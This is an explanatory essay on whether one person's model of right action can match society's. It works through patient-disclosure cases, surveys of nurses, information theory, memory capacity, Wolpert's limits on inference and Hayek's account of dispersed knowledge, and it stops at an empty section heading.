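# Can One Person's Model of Right Action Match the Model Held by Society?

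## What a moral model is and what it would mean to match society's

Members of a society draw on different training, upbringings and facts when they judge what people may and ought to do. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each studied how a group's judgements and knowledge relate to those of its members. Whether one person could hold the same model of right action as the society they live in depends on how we define "model", "society's" and "match", each of which has more than one reasonable meaning.

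On a cancer ward in an American hospital, a patient's brother stops a nurse in the corridor and asks whether his sister is dying. The nurse knows things that few others in the building know. The patient cried after her last scan and changed the subject when her brother was mentioned, and he is the one who will drive her home and give her the tablets.

Other people hold other parts of the judgement, with lawmakers and regulators holding the legal part. Guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, on the federal health privacy rules covers almost exactly this situation. A nurse may discuss a patient's health with the patient's brother if she first tells the patient she plans to and the patient does not object. The nurse may not do so if the patient has said she does not want her family to know. Even with the patient's agreement, the nurse may share only what the brother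 needs to know about the care or the payment for it.

The nursing profession holds another part of society's model. In *The ICN Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2021), the International Council of Nurses asks nurses to keep personal information confidential, to promote respect for the customs and beliefs of individuals and families, and to ensure that patients and families receive accurate and timely information in a way that suits the patient's culture. These duties conflict when a patient's brother asks about something she has not agreed to share. Nurses' primary responsibility to "people requiring care" does not resolve the conflict, because the Council counts families among those people. The Council describes the code as something to build on, together with each country's laws and professional standards.

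Only the family knows how it handles bad news. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, China. Relatives usually decided among themselves whether, when and in what words to tell the patient. In one family, the eldest uncle had the final say and opposed telling the grandmother. The brother who paid most of the treatment costs agreed, and everyone else followed. If the man in the corridor grew up with similar customs, he may expect to hear the news before his sister does, but under the American guidance her agreement comes first.

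The patient's own preference could settle who should hear the prognosis and make decisions. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, an article on talking with patients who have an aggressive brain tumour, recommends asking patients whether they want to receive information directly or would prefer their relatives to receive it and decide. A patient's right to information includes the right to let someone else receive it and decide.

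### From situations to verdicts

A moral model is whatever lets an agent go from a description of a situation to a verdict on what he or she may or ought to do. The nurse has one, though she has probably never written it down. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, formalize the idea. A context K is a situation in which an agent has to choose among some options. A rightness function R assigns to every context the set R(K) of options that are permissible there. R(K) can contain all the options, only one, or none, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma.

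In the corridor, the nurse could tell the brother everything, tell him only what he needs to look after his sister, say nothing, or ask the patient first. Suppose the HHS guidance were the only standard. If the patient has heard what the nurse plans to do and has not objected, every option is permissible except telling him everything. If the patient has said no, only saying nothing and asking the patient first are permissible. R(K) therefore differs between the two contexts, even though the options are the same.

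Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why the verdict has to depend on the whole context. A polite dinner guest does not take the biggest slice of cake. The guest may therefore take a medium slice when there is also a big and a small one, but not when only the medium and small slices are left. No fixed ranking of the slices produces both verdicts, because the first requires the medium slice to rank at least as high as the small one and the second requires it to rank lower. A list of good and bad acts is therefore not enough for a moral model, which has to give a verdict in each context.

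A rightness function records verdicts but not the reasons for them. Two moral theories can agree on every verdict but disagree about why acts are permissible, so someone could share all of society's verdicts for entirely different reasons. Dietrich and List cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that his favourite versions of three rival theories make essentially the same recommendations, although only one of them starts from the consequences of acts.

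### Two senses of "morality"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality" from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for their own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions.

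An anthropologist who reports that relatives in some town decide what a patient is told is describing a morality, and she can do so without judging whether the relatives act well. Someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense is committed to regarding some behaviour as wrong, perhaps including behaviour that tempts her. Ethical relativists deny that a universal normative code exists. People who believe in one can accept that no society has ever put it forward.

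Here, "society's model" means the judgements people actually make and the rules they follow, whether or not they are correct.

A large society's moral code is hard to identify, even when the aim is only to describe it. In a small, homogeneous society, almost everyone may accept the same guide to behaviour. In a larger one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often belong to groups, many of them religious, whose guides conflict with the one society puts forward, and there may be no single code that the whole society regards as most important. The encyclopedia also argues that persistent moral disagreement makes morality more like a pickup basketball game, which has no authoritative judge, than a professional one, in which the referee's call determines what counts as a foul. It takes this distinction from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Anyone who wants to talk about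 society's model therefore has to construct it from what the members think and do, and there are several ways to do that.

### Four readings of society's model

*Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China* (Ko, Shamsalizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 373 nurses at four hospitals in Wuhan. When asked whether patients with a poor prognosis should learn of it, 254 said yes and 119 said no. If these nurses were a small society, its model could be any of the following.

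- The pooled model is everything that the moral models of all the members contain between them. Here that means both answers, the reasons behind them, and whatever each nurse has learnt about how patients take bad news.
- The average verdict is the mean of the members' judgements on a given case. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, it comes to 0.68, which no nurse could have answered, since the question allowed only yes or no.
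- The majority model is the set of moral propositions that more than half of the members accept, taken one at a time. It contains the proposition that these patients should learn of their prognosis, and it contains nothing of the minority's case.
- The practised rules are the rules that members in fact follow, expect of each other and enforce.

The rules practised on these wards do not seem to match the majority's opinion closely. Only 75 of the nurses (20.1%) said that they fully informed patients, while 163 (43.7%) said that they fully informed families, and 71% said that relatives always or often asked them to keep bad news from the patient. Part of this gap may not be a conflict, because 228 of the nurses thought that the physician in charge should deliver the news, and a nurse can consistently want the patient to know without telling the patient herself. The gap is harder to explain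 in a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, which Hu and colleagues cite. In that survey, 70.5% supported telling patients their diagnosis directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice.

Society's model also depends on who counts as a member. Ko and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of Chinese studies in which 81.8% of cancer patients preferred disclosure of the prognosis, compared with 32.4% of family members. A majority model would therefore favour disclosure if it counted only patients, but not if it counted only relatives.

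### Three kinds of match

The strongest kind of match is a full copy, where the individual's model contains everything in society's. A weaker kind is agreement in verdicts, where the individual reaches the same judgements as society on some share of cases, by whatever reasoning. A claim of this kind has to state the share, because agreeing in nine cases out of ten differs from agreeing in all of them. The weakest kind is compatible conduct, where the individual need only act as the practised rules require, whatever he or she believes.

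One of the 254 nurses who said yes might think that patients should learn of a poor prognosis because they have a right to plan their last months. She might still leave the decision to the family, as everyone on her ward does and expects her to do. The table covers whether her model matches society's on this one question.

| Society's model, read as | Full copy | Agreement in verdicts | Compatible conduct |
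|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | No: she lacks the other nurses' reasons and experience | Unsettled: the pool contains both answers | Does not apply |
| Average verdict | No: her answer is a plain yes, not 0.68 | Roughly: she is on the same side, 0.32 away | Does not apply |
| Majority model | Yes: it holds one proposition here, and she accepts it | Yes | Does not apply |
| Practised rules | Only if she also knows every exception to the rule | No: she thinks the patient should know | Yes |

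The last column has a single entry because compatible conduct depends only on the practised rules. Copying the full majority model is easy here because the table covers only one question.

### What two people know only together

A pooled model can contain conclusions that no member has drawn. Halpern and Moses (1990) developed terms for this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They were studying networks of computers, but the terms apply equally to people. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know that fact.

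Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a building from their father, and a chain store offers to rent the ground floor. Ana knows that their father promised the baker who works there another five years at the old rent. She doesn't know how moving would affect the baker, and she believes heirs may pay to get out of such a promise if nobody suffers much as a result. Ben knows that the baker has borrowed heavily against the shop and that losing it would ruin him. But he has never heard of the promise, and he believes a landlord who has promised nothing may choose the better tenant. Both accept that nobody may break a promise when doing so would ruin the person who relied on it.

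Ana knows that there was a promise, and Ben is in a position to know that if there was one, they must keep it. Neither knows that they owe the baker his five years. Halpern and Moses use the same pattern to illustrate distributed knowledge. If one member of a group knows A and another knows that if A then B, the group has distributed knowledge of B.

Distributed knowledge is narrower than a pooled model in one respect. Halpern and Moses require that whatever an agent knows is true, so no two pieces of knowledge can contradict each other. Moral judgements can contradict each other, as when the 254 nurses and the 119 gave opposite answers to one question. Combining those answers produces a disagreement rather than a conclusion like the one that came from combining Ana's knowledge with Ben's.

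If Ana mentions the promise to Ben, he knows what they owe. If Ben then tells her about the loan, they both know. Common knowledge also requires that each knows that the other knows, that each knows this in turn, and so on without end. A face-to-face conversation normally produces it. If a lawyer instead sent them separate letters, and neither letter mentioned the other, both would know what they owe but would lack common knowledge, because each could still wonder whether the other knew.

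This can affect what people are able to work out. Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. If two are muddy, every child sees at least one muddy forehead, so they all know that someone is muddy. Their father keeps asking whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and none ever can. But if he first announces to them all that at least one of them is muddy, both muddy children answer no to his first question and yes to his second, because each realises that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen only clean faces. The announcement helped because it was public. Telling each child privately what they already knew would have been useless.

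Ordinary life has many examples of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention the handshake that seals an agreement and the red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers. Many rules that people follow in practice depend on something similar, since people often follow a rule because they expect others to follow it and to expect them to do the same.

### Bits and entropy

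We can compare the sizes of two moral models by measuring them in bits, a unit from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy is the average information, in bits, gained by learning which of several possibilities holds. It equals the sum, over all the possibilities, of each one's probability times the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability.

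The Wuhan survey will do as an example. Pick one of the 373 nurses at random. The chance that she said yes is 0.681 and the chance that she said no is 0.319, so the entropy of her answer is

0.681 × log₂(1/0.681) + 0.319 × log₂(1/0.319) = 0.377 + 0.526 ≈ 0.90 bits.

Learning whether each nurse said yes or no can take less than one question per nurse, on average, if we ask about several nurses at once. For two nurses, the best first question is "Did both say yes?", which has a 46% chance of settling both answers. If the answer is no, the next question is whether only the first said yes, and if that is also wrong, the last is whether only the second did. This takes an average of 1.86 questions for the pair, or 0.93 per nurse, and larger batches bring the figure closer to 0.90. Recording all 373 answers would take about 337 bits instead of 373.

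If the nurses had all agreed, the entropy would have been zero, and anyone who knew their shared answer could have given each nurse's answer without asking. If they had split evenly, the entropy would have been one bit per nurse. The more the members of a society agree, the fewer bits it takes to record their verdicts. A person's memory capacity can also be measured in bits.

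## Whether one mind can store everything a society's members know about right action

If a society's pooled model takes more bits to record than one person can remember, nobody can hold a full copy of it.

1. The pooled model contains everything that each member's model contains.
2. Members' models differ, and no single one of them settles what all the others contain.
3. A single mind has a finite capacity, which is smaller than the pooled model.
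4. Therefore no member can hold a full copy of the pooled model.

Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts come from work done for other purposes, mainly the mathematics of communication and experiments on memory. The closest work is probably *Bounded Morality* by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), which models how an agent divides limited resources between considering more people and thinking further ahead, but does not compare one person's model with one pooled from a society's members.

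Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is enough to show that no member currently holds the whole pool, but only premise 3 rules out a member learning the rest.

### What the members' models add up to

Write M₁ for the first member's model, M₂ for the second's, and so on up to Mₙ. H(Mᵢ) is the entropy of member i's model, and the joint entropy H(M₁, …, Mₙ) is the average number of yes-or-no answers that an outsider would need in order to learn all the models. For every member i,

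H(M₁, …, Mₙ) ≥ H(Mᵢ).

To see why, suppose an outsider learns member i's model first and then asks about whatever is still uncertain in the others. The remaining questions can't reduce the total. They add nothing only if Mᵢ already determines every other model, that is, if every other model is a function of Mᵢ. In that case the two sides are equal.

Suppose that a town has 1,000 inhabitants. They share 10,000 bits of moral knowledge, such as the rules that everybody learns at school, and each has another 500 bits that are independent of what anyone else knows. An outsider needs the shared part once and all 1,000 private parts, so the pool comes to

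10,000 + 1,000 × 500 = 510,000 bits.

Each inhabitant holds 10,500 bits, or about 2% of the pool. But if the private part were zero, the pool would shrink to 10,000 bits and every inhabitant would hold all of it. A million people with identical models would have a pool no larger than one person's. Partial overlap also shrinks the pool. If the town consisted of 500 couples who told each other everything, there would be only 500 different private parts, and the pool would be 260,000 bits.

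The formula counts who holds each view as well as which views exist. In the Wuhan survey, recording each nurse's answer takes about 337 bits, while recording that 254 of the 373 said yes takes fewer than nine, because there are only 374 possible totals. A pool that records what people think, but not who thinks it, can therefore be much smaller. Leaving out the names shrinks the pool by a smaller proportion when people know detailed and different things. It would remove only about 8,500 of the 510,000 bits in the town's pool.

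Premise 2 is true if each member lacks even one fact in the pool. Ana's model didn't settle whether the baker had borrowed against his shop, and what the brother in the hospital corridor had learnt need not have told him that his sister cried after her scan. The inequality alone is therefore weak, because it holds whether a member lacks one bit of the pool or nearly all of it.

A determined inhabitant could still catch up by learning the town's 510,000 bits, which would fit into a plain text file of about 11,000 words.

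### How much a person can remember

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates in several ways that a normal adult retains around a billion bits of information from experience. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains how Landauer reached this figure. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. To allow for lucky guesses, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

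Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they spent memorizing it and got about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also points out that Landauer left some kinds of learning unmeasured, such as learning to ride a bicycle. Some moral knowledge, such as knowing from a patient's face when to stop talking, may be more like riding a bicycle than remembering a sentence.

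In our imaginary town, each additional inhabitant adds 500 bits to the pool. At that rate, a society of about two million people would have a pool of a billion bits, and one of 50 million would have 25 billion. The 500-bit figure is invented, but it is modest. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reviews research on how fast people handle information, speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, so 500 bits is about 13 seconds of talk.

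Landauer's figure estimates how much people remember, not how much the brain could hold, a distinction he made in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Estimates of what the brain could hold are much higher. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, reports a calculation by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who multiplied the number of synapses, about 100 trillion, by about five bits for the range of strengths each can have, and got an upper bound of roughly 50 terabytes. They also estimated that people process about 10 bits per second in activities such as typing, speaking, memorizing digits and solving Rubik's cubes. Someone who took in information at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would accumulate less than four gigabytes.

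The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to premise 3:

| Estimate of capacity | Approximate bits | Society whose pool would fill it, at 500 private bits each |
|---|---|---|
| What adults remember (Landauer) | 1 billion | 2 million people |
| 10 bits per second for 100 years (Zheng and Meister, reported by Cook) | 32 billion | 63 million people |
| All synapses, upper bound (Zheng and Meister, reported by Cook) | 400 trillion | 800 billion people |

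If synapses were the only limit, one brain could store 500 bits about every person alive in a hundredth of its capacity. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), which discusses whether people might keep everything they perceive, finds that published estimates of brain capacity differ widely and that a limit on storage is hard to establish. Its other two reasons for doubting boundless memory are that a huge store is hard to search and that most of what people perceive is of little later use. Both reasons also apply to a store of other people's moral knowledge. The nurse has perhaps a few seconds to answer the brother, and nearly everything that 50 million other people know is irrelevant to him.

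*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. When someone types, choosing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* mentions Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. People learn what others think about right and wrong mostly by listening and reading, so the limit probably applies here.

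A person would run out of time to learn what everyone else knows about right action before running out of memory to store it. If a woman listened to each of 50 million fellow citizens for one minute, eight hours a day, she would need about 285 years. By then all of them would have died, most after changing their minds about something. She could read summaries instead, but summaries leave things out, so she would not acquire everything the citizens know.

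So premise 3 is plausible for a large society, mainly because people take in information slowly and not because the brain fills up. It may well be false for a village.

### Principles take less room than circumstances

Entropy measures an outsider's uncertainty about which model someone has. Kolmogorov complexity measures the size of one particular model, as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A row of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because any program that prints it has to contain the record in some form.

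A moral model that looks large may follow from a short rule. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe each situation on a ward, such as whether the patient has objected and whether the relative will look after her at home. These facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a table recording whether the nurse may answer the relative in each case takes more than a million bits. But the whole table might follow from one 74-character sentence, which takes about 600 bits at eight bits per character: "Answer the relative if the patient knows you plan to and has not objected."

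Most tables can't be generated by a program much shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table. Whether a society's moral judgements take much space to store therefore depends on how regular they are. Particularists, who doubt that principles can capture what is right in every case, would expect less regularity than a defender of the ten commandments would. Some regularity must exist, though, because two people often agree about a case that is new to both of them, which would be a coincidence if each verdict were like a separate coin toss.

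However, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine that runs the program, as Wolpert (2007) notes in *Physical limits of inference*, although the difference between any two machines is bounded. Similarly, moral rules are short partly because they rely on what the reader already knows. The sentence about the relative is enough for a nurse who knows what counts as objecting, but a new colleague from another country might need several pages of explanation to tell whether a patient who looks away and says "whatever you think best" is objecting.

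Moral judgements on a long list of cases take up little memory, even without compression. One survey of everyday norms covers 555 situations. A verdict on a ten-point scale takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 555 verdicts take at most about 1,850 bits. Describing each situation might take another 500 bits, for a total of roughly 280,000 bits, which is less than a thousandth of Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for human memory. With the situations already in memory, a billion bits would hold the separate verdicts of about 540,000 people on all 555.

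Facts about circumstances are far more numerous than principles. Ana and Ben can share the principle "Don't break a promise when doing so would ruin the person who relied on it" with millions of others. But each promise has its own maker, recipient and consequences, and people keep making new promises. The fact that the baker borrowed against his shop can't be derived from any short rule. If no one has the capacity to hold the pooled model, it's probably because of facts like these, since the principles would fit many times over.

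### Working out what follows

Even a person who managed to store the whole pool might not know what it implied. The entropy formula doesn't capture this problem, because it counts whatever Mᵢ determines as already part of Mᵢ. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example. The product of two huge prime numbers determines which primes were multiplied, but someone who is told the product may have no practical way to find them.

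Ana and Ben each needed one fact from the other to see what they owed the baker. To find every pair of facts that leads to a new conclusion, someone who stored two million such facts would have to check about two trillion pairs. At one pair per second, this would take more than 60,000 years.

Kanwal and colleagues formalize the trade-off between knowing about more people and thinking harder about them. They represent a moral situation as a network, in which the points are people or other beings that matter and the links show who can directly affect whom. An agent's breadth, b, is the number of points and links that it represents separately. Its depth, H (not to be confused with entropy), is the number of steps for which it traces the consequences of an action. In their simplest model, the cost of thinking is

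αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of working out what will happen. An agent with a fixed budget has to give up depth to gain breadth. If p is 1 and the second term makes up most of the cost, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth.

Their worked example is a moderator who wants to reduce polarization among five people: two extremists, two moderates and a connector. She can sanction the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. If she looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better, with a score of −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning the extremists alone. If she looks ten steps ahead, it seems worse, with −0.715 against −0.581, because resentment has had time to cause a backlash. Sanctioning the extremists alone is also better in the long run. A moderator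 who looked far ahead but didn't distinguish the connector from the extremists would miss this option too, because she would have to treat all three the same way.

Kanwal and colleagues chose the equations behind these scores, and their formula for cost is a simplifying assumption, so we can't infer from the example how severe the trade-off is for real people. But it does show why storing more moral knowledge need not lead to better judgements. A nurse who tried to consider what every relative and colleague knew would have less time to think about how her answer would affect the patient.

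### Agreement with an imperfect copy

Storing a full copy of society's model is demanding, but agreeing with its verdicts takes surprisingly little memory because of lossy compression, which stores something in fewer bits but with some errors.

Suppose a man wants to remember society's verdicts on three cases but has room for only one bit. Each verdict is independently equally likely to be yes or no. If he stores the first verdict and guesses the other two, he gets two out of three right on average. He does better if he stores whichever answer is more common among the three and gives it every time. Of the eight possible sets of verdicts, he gets two entirely right (all yes and all no) and makes one mistake in each of the other six, so on average he is right 75% of the time.

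Longer lists allow more efficient schemes. Seven verdicts can form 128 patterns, and 16 of these can be chosen so that every pattern differs from one of the 16 in at most one verdict. Remembering which of the 16 is nearest takes four bits and gets 87.5% of the verdicts right. Remembering four verdicts exactly and guessing the other three also takes four bits but gets only about 79% right.

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the limit that such schemes approach as the lists get longer. For independent verdicts that are equally likely to be yes or no, let D be the share of mistakes that we are willing to accept, up to one half. The minimum number of bits per verdict is

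R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D)).

Here h(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose less likely answer has probability D. If we accept no mistakes, h(D) is zero and each verdict takes one full bit. With half a bit per verdict, h(D) is one half and D is about 0.11, so half the memory still allows about 89% agreement over a long list. A quarter of a bit allows about 79%, and a tenth of a bit about 68%.

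With a billion bits, someone could store a billion such verdicts exactly, or two billion with 89% of them right. Two billion verdicts would cover a new case every 1.25 seconds for 80 years. The number of people in the society no longer matters, because someone who wants to agree with the majority needs only one answer per case. The size argument therefore rules out a full copy of a large society's pooled model, but not close agreement in verdicts.

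These figures would be too pessimistic for most real moral judgements, since independent fifty-fifty verdicts are the hardest kind of yes-or-no verdict to compress. If society permits 95% of the acts on some list, a person who approves of everything agrees with society 95% of the time without remembering anything, but also approves of every act on the list that society forbids. The formula counts all mistakes equally, so a person can have a high rate of agreement and still make the mistakes that matter most.

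The figures are also optimistic because the schemes assume that someone sees the whole list of verdicts before deciding what to store, whereas a child learning what her society thinks sees a small, haphazard sample. Experiments are needed to determine how closely people agree in practice.

### A model that includes the person who holds it

The size argument would not apply to a mind with unlimited memory and time, but a second argument would. Anyone who models their own society is part of it, so a complete model would have to include their own judgements, even those they are about to make.

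Wolpert studies this situation in very general terms. He defines an inference device as a pair of functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function, X, gives the device's starting state, including the question to be answered. The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's answer, yes or no. A person who thinks about a question in the morning and answers it at noon is an inference device in this sense, and so is a person who uses a computer to find the answer.

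A device infers a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if it can correctly answer whether the quantity has each value it could have, with questions such as "Will it be sunny?" or "Will it rain?" For each question, there must be some setup that gives the correct answer in every possible history in which the device starts with that setup.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer at least one quantity. In the proof, that quantity is the device's own answer to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no, so the correct answer was yes.

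Wolpert uses this theorem against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee the whole future. A second intellect might be able to predict the first one's answers, but the two combined would still be a device, so there would be a question they couldn't answer correctly. Wolpert attributes this limit to the device being part of the universe it draws conclusions about. The limit doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a shortage of computing power. He compares it to Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

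A village vote can create the same difficulty. Nine villagers are deciding whether a farmer may fence off a path. Four have voted yes, four have voted no, and Irene is last. Before she votes, her neighbours ask her to predict the result. She has decided to vote against whatever she predicts, to show that nobody can take her for granted. Her vote will break the tie, so either prediction will be wrong. Irene could know everything about the other eight villagers and still be unable to predict the result correctly. A neighbour who knew her plan could do so once he heard her prediction.

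Wolpert also proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other, so that neither restricts which questions the other can consider. In his example, someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob thinks "yes", he is right only if Alice also thinks "yes", but then she is wrong. If Bob thinks "no", he is right only if Alice also thinks "no", and again she is wrong. So at least one of them must be wrong, however intelligent they are.

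It follows that in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. If people were devices of this kind, a society could contain at most one member who was certain to be right about what each of the others would conclude.

Neither theorem stops people from being right nearly all the time. A device fails to infer a quantity if even one question about it has no setup that guarantees a correct answer. Irene can't predict this vote, but she might correctly predict the next thousand if, in each, she doesn't have the casting vote or doesn't insist on proving herself wrong. Dropping the demand for certainty doesn't remove every limit, because Wolpert also presents a result about two devices' probabilities of error. But most questions about society's moral views, such as whether the neighbours will disapprove of a broken promise, don't depend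 on how someone answers them.

One person's judgement also makes little difference to society's model under most definitions of it. If one of the 373 nurses in Wuhan had changed her answer, the average verdict of 0.68 would have moved by less than 0.003. She could therefore know the average almost exactly even if she couldn't predict her own answer at all. The pooled model includes her answer along with everyone else's, so she can't be guaranteed to have a full copy of it, but this hardly affects her agreement with the average or the majority.

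The economist Friedrich Hayek reaches a related conclusion in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argues that an apparatus that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies. A machine that sorts objects by length has to respond differently to many lengths, although each object has only one. If objects can have or lack many properties, the apparatus has to distinguish every combination, and each added property doubles the number of combinations. Hayek concludes that a human brain can never explain its own workings in detail, and that a more complex brain could explain ours but not its own.

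Lewis (2017) describes this argument as computational. It resembles the size argument, but Hayek counts classes instead of bits, which changes the result. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings it falls under, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of combinations it can tell apart. Twenty yes-or-no properties produce over a million combinations, but 20 switches can record any one of them. Measured in bits, the record is no larger than the description of the object. Similarly, Hayek himself notes that a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999 can perform many more different calculations than it can count. This is possible because the machine doesn't have to store each calculation separately.

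Hayek argues more convincingly that a model has to represent how things would behave in many situations, not only the present one. The same is true of a moral model. A woman who knows what all her neighbours think today about fencing off a path may not know what they would think if the farmer were ill, or if the path led to a school. To copy their models fully, she would also need their answers to such questions, including ones nobody has asked them yet.

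Hayek also distinguishes explaining the principle on which something works from explaining what it will do in a particular case. He thinks people can understand the principle on which the brain operates even though they can't predict its operations in detail. Similarly, the woman could understand how her neighbours usually weigh a farmer's property against a customary right of way and still have to ask them about this path.

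## What the person on the spot knows and what only the group can see

Even someone who could remember everything a society's members know would still have to collect it from them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of this knowledge cannot be collected in one place while it is still useful. He was writing about economic planning, when economists disagreed about whether one authority could run an economy better than many people planning separately.

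### Knowledge of time and place

No one person ever knows everybody's preferences, all the available resources and all the relevant facts. If someone did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Instead, this knowledge is scattered among separate people in pieces that are often incomplete and contradictory. For Hayek, the choice between central planning and separate plans therefore depends on whether it is easier to bring all the pieces to one authority or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together.

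The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek accepts that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, though someone still has to choose the experts. This report calls the other kind local knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek thinks such knowledge is as useful to society as knowing a better technique, and that almost everyone has some that nobody else has.

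Local knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek points out that goods keep flowing only because people constantly adjust to events they didn't know about the day before, such as a supplier failing to deliver. If an authority waited for complete reports before deciding, the situation would already have changed.

Statistics also lose details that matter. To compile a total, someone has to count things as the same even when they differ in quality or location. A ministry's table might show 400 tonnes of coal in a district, while the manager of a foundry knows that half of it is wet and the rest is across a frozen river. Unlimited data storage wouldn't solve this problem, because the details are lost before the data reach the ministry.

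Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision. But that person can't decide well on local knowledge alone, because events elsewhere affect what he ought to do.

### How a price passes on a summary

Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine floods, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, less tin is left for everyone else, and the price rises. A canner doesn't need to know which happened, or where. She sees that tin costs more and moves some of her fruit into glass jars. If enough canners do the same, the price of glass rises too, and people who use glass for other purposes start using less of it without hearing about the mine.

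Hayek compares these people to an engineer who watches a few dials instead of the whole machine. He doesn't claim that their adjustments are perfect, and he notes that rigid prices guide them less well. He argues that the canners reach their solution without a single mind that has all the information, though he allows that such a mind might conceivably have reached it too.

A price is an extreme form of lossy compression. The cannery owner can't tell from the price of tin what happened at the mine, but that price contains nearly everything about the mine that matters to her choice between tin and glass.

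Hayek also explains why people may miss the right answer even when it follows from what they know between them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written that when consumers value goods, they automatically value the means of producing them too. Hayek objects that one statement can imply another only for a mind that has all the relevant statements before it. What Ana and Ben owed the baker followed from what they knew between them, but neither could work it out until they talked.

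### Why people might not report what they know

Even knowledge that is easy to communicate may not reach the group, because people can have reasons to misreport it. This problem is separate from Hayek's, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz gave it a precise form. In 1960 he described an economic institution as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Andrä and Broll explain in *The Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* that early work on such systems dealt mostly with information and its costs and left incentives aside. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced the idea of incentive compatibility. A system is incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by reporting truthfully.

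The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) illustrates the problem with an example in which Erika may sell her piano to Peter. Each knows what the piano is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. They agree to write down a price at the same time and, if Peter's is higher, to trade at the price halfway between the two. If both wrote down what the piano was worth to them, they would trade whenever Peter valued it more than Erika did.

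But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than her true value. If Peter's offer is well above her asking price, she gets a higher price. She loses a few sales, but these would have earned her almost nothing. Peter does better by offering slightly less than his true value, for the same reason.

Suppose the piano could be worth anything from nothing to €1,000 to either of them, with every value equally likely. If each sets their bid as a linear function of their value, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter values the piano at least €250 more than Erika does. If it is worth €400 to her and €600 to him, she asks for about €517, he offers about €483, and there is no sale, although a price of €500 would have suited both. Over all possible values, they miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales but lose only about 16% of the total gain, because the sales they miss are the least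 valuable. The Academy reports a proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no other system could do better on average, as long as both are free to refuse a trade.

Hayek's problem hardly arises for Erika because her value is a single number, which she could send in a second. It would arise for an honest nurse who tried to tell a hospital's managers everything she had noticed about her patients. A village that asks each household how often it could sit with a dying neighbour may have both problems. Some households will claim to be busier than they are. Others will answer honestly but be unable to explain why the neighbour relaxes when one daughter visits and not when the other does.

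### The argument applied to ethics

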